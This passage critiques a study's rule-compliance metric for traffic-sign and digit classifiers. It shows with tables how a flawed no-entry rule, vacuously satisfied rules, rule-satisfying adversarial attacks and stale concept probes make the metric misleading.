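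The rule lacks an attribute. "White with a red border" is a poor description of a German no-entry sign, which is a red disc with a white bar. It suits the "no vehicles" sign, an empty white disc with a red border. Whichever sign was meant, the rule needs an attribute for a barred or an empty face, and the concept set has neither. The drawing program can't supply examples of an empty face, because it puts a symbol on every sign. CARE does have "red circle" and "blank circle", which separate both signs from the speed limits.

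Rule compliance is the share of rules that hold, averaged over the images. If each equivalence counts as one rule, there are eight rules, and they give these results for a photograph of a 50 km/h sign.

| Network's answer | Attributes detected | Rules broken | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed limit 50 | circle, white with red border, 50 | no entry | 7 of 8 |
| no entry | circle, white with red border, 50 | speed limit 50 | 7 of 8 |
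| speed limit 50 | white with red border, 50 | speed limit 50 | 7 of 8 |
| roadworks | none | none | 8 of 8 |

The first row shows a perfect network with perfect probes. Its score is the same as that of a network that misclassifies the speed limit sign as "no entry", and of one whose probe misses the circle. The last row has the highest score, although its class is wrong and its probes detect nothing. Removing the no-entry rule would raise the first row to full compliance, but the last row would also keep its full score.

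The rules for handwritten digits contain a similar conflict. Under one rule, an eight has a crossing, but under another, anything with a crossing is a four or a seven. If both rules apply, the network breaks one of them whenever it classifies an image as an eight. The list also includes a looser version of the second rule that allows eights, so the two versions may be meant as alternatives.

### Rules that hold because nothing is detected

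The rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" counts as satisfied whenever the probes do not detect both attributes in an image, whatever the network predicts. Dankworth and colleagues concede this in their discussion and use compliance only to check that their attacks work as intended, not as a measure of success.

An equivalence is a little harder to satisfy in this way, because a network that answers "stop sign" breaks the rule if the attributes are missing. But each answer can break only the rule for its own class. If the probes never detect anything, compliance is

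$$1 - \frac{s}{8},$$

where $s$ is the share of images to which the network gives one of the eight classes with a rule. Compliance can't fall below 87.5%, and it is 95.6% if $s$ is 35%.

Retraining raised the VGG-16's compliance with the rules from 91.0% to 95.6%, while the F1 score of its symbol probes fell from 0.653 to 0.015. We would expect higher compliance if the probes had almost stopped detecting symbols, so the increase is not evidence that the network had learned to follow the rules.

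The control attack, which makes images satisfy the rules better, shows how much compliance with the rules and accuracy can differ. The table combines two sets of results for the sign networks before retraining.

| Network | Compliance, ordinary photographs | Compliance, after the rule-satisfying attack | Photographs misclassified after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 93.7% | 98.2% | 86.5% |
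| M3 | 93.8% | 99.3% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-8 | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Vision transformer | 82.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 91.0% | 100% | 100% |

VGG-16 satisfied every rule on these images but misclassified all of them. For all five networks, the rule-satisfying attack caused at least as many misclassifications as the rule-breaking one. The faulty no-entry rule may be partly responsible, because an attack can satisfy it on a speed-limit sign only by changing the class or hiding an attribute. An attack can also easily satisfy all eight rules by pushing the network towards one of the 35 sign classes that have no rule.

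### When the probe is at fault

A broken rule doesn't necessarily mean the network has made a mistake either. The next table gives the probes' F1 scores on the drawn signs, averaged over the attributes in each group, and the network's score on real signs before retraining.

| Network | Colour probes | Shape probes | Symbol probes | Sign classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.456 | 0.968 |
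| M3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.530 | 0.985 |
| ResNet-8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.448 | 0.831 |
| Vision transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.223 | 0.917 |
| VGG-16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.880 |

The transformer's probe for the number 50 scored only 0.150, so it misses most instances of the number or detects many that aren't there. If it does as badly on photographs, most correct answers of "speed limit 50" will break the 50 km/h rule. But a network with an overall score of 0.917 almost certainly can tell the common speed limits apart. It probably represents the numbers in a form that these linear probes can't detect, or that they didn't learn to detect from the drawings. Some symbols occur only 15 times in the set, which leaves about nine training examples.

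Retraining adds another source of error. Dankworth and colleagues kept the probes fixed while the network changed, so the probe for "octagonal" may measure a direction that no longer represents that attribute. This could explain why VGG-16 had poor symbol scores after retraining even though its class predictions improved from 0.880 to 0.992. Training new probes on the retrained network would show whether it still represents the symbols.

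To find out what went wrong in a particular case, someone has to look at the altered image and label its attributes and class. If the plate is still a red octagon and the network doesn't classify the sign as a stop sign, the network is wrong. If the plate has turned grey or was never octagonal, the probe is wrong. If the network and the probes are both right, as with a correctly classified 50 km/h sign, the rule needs correcting.
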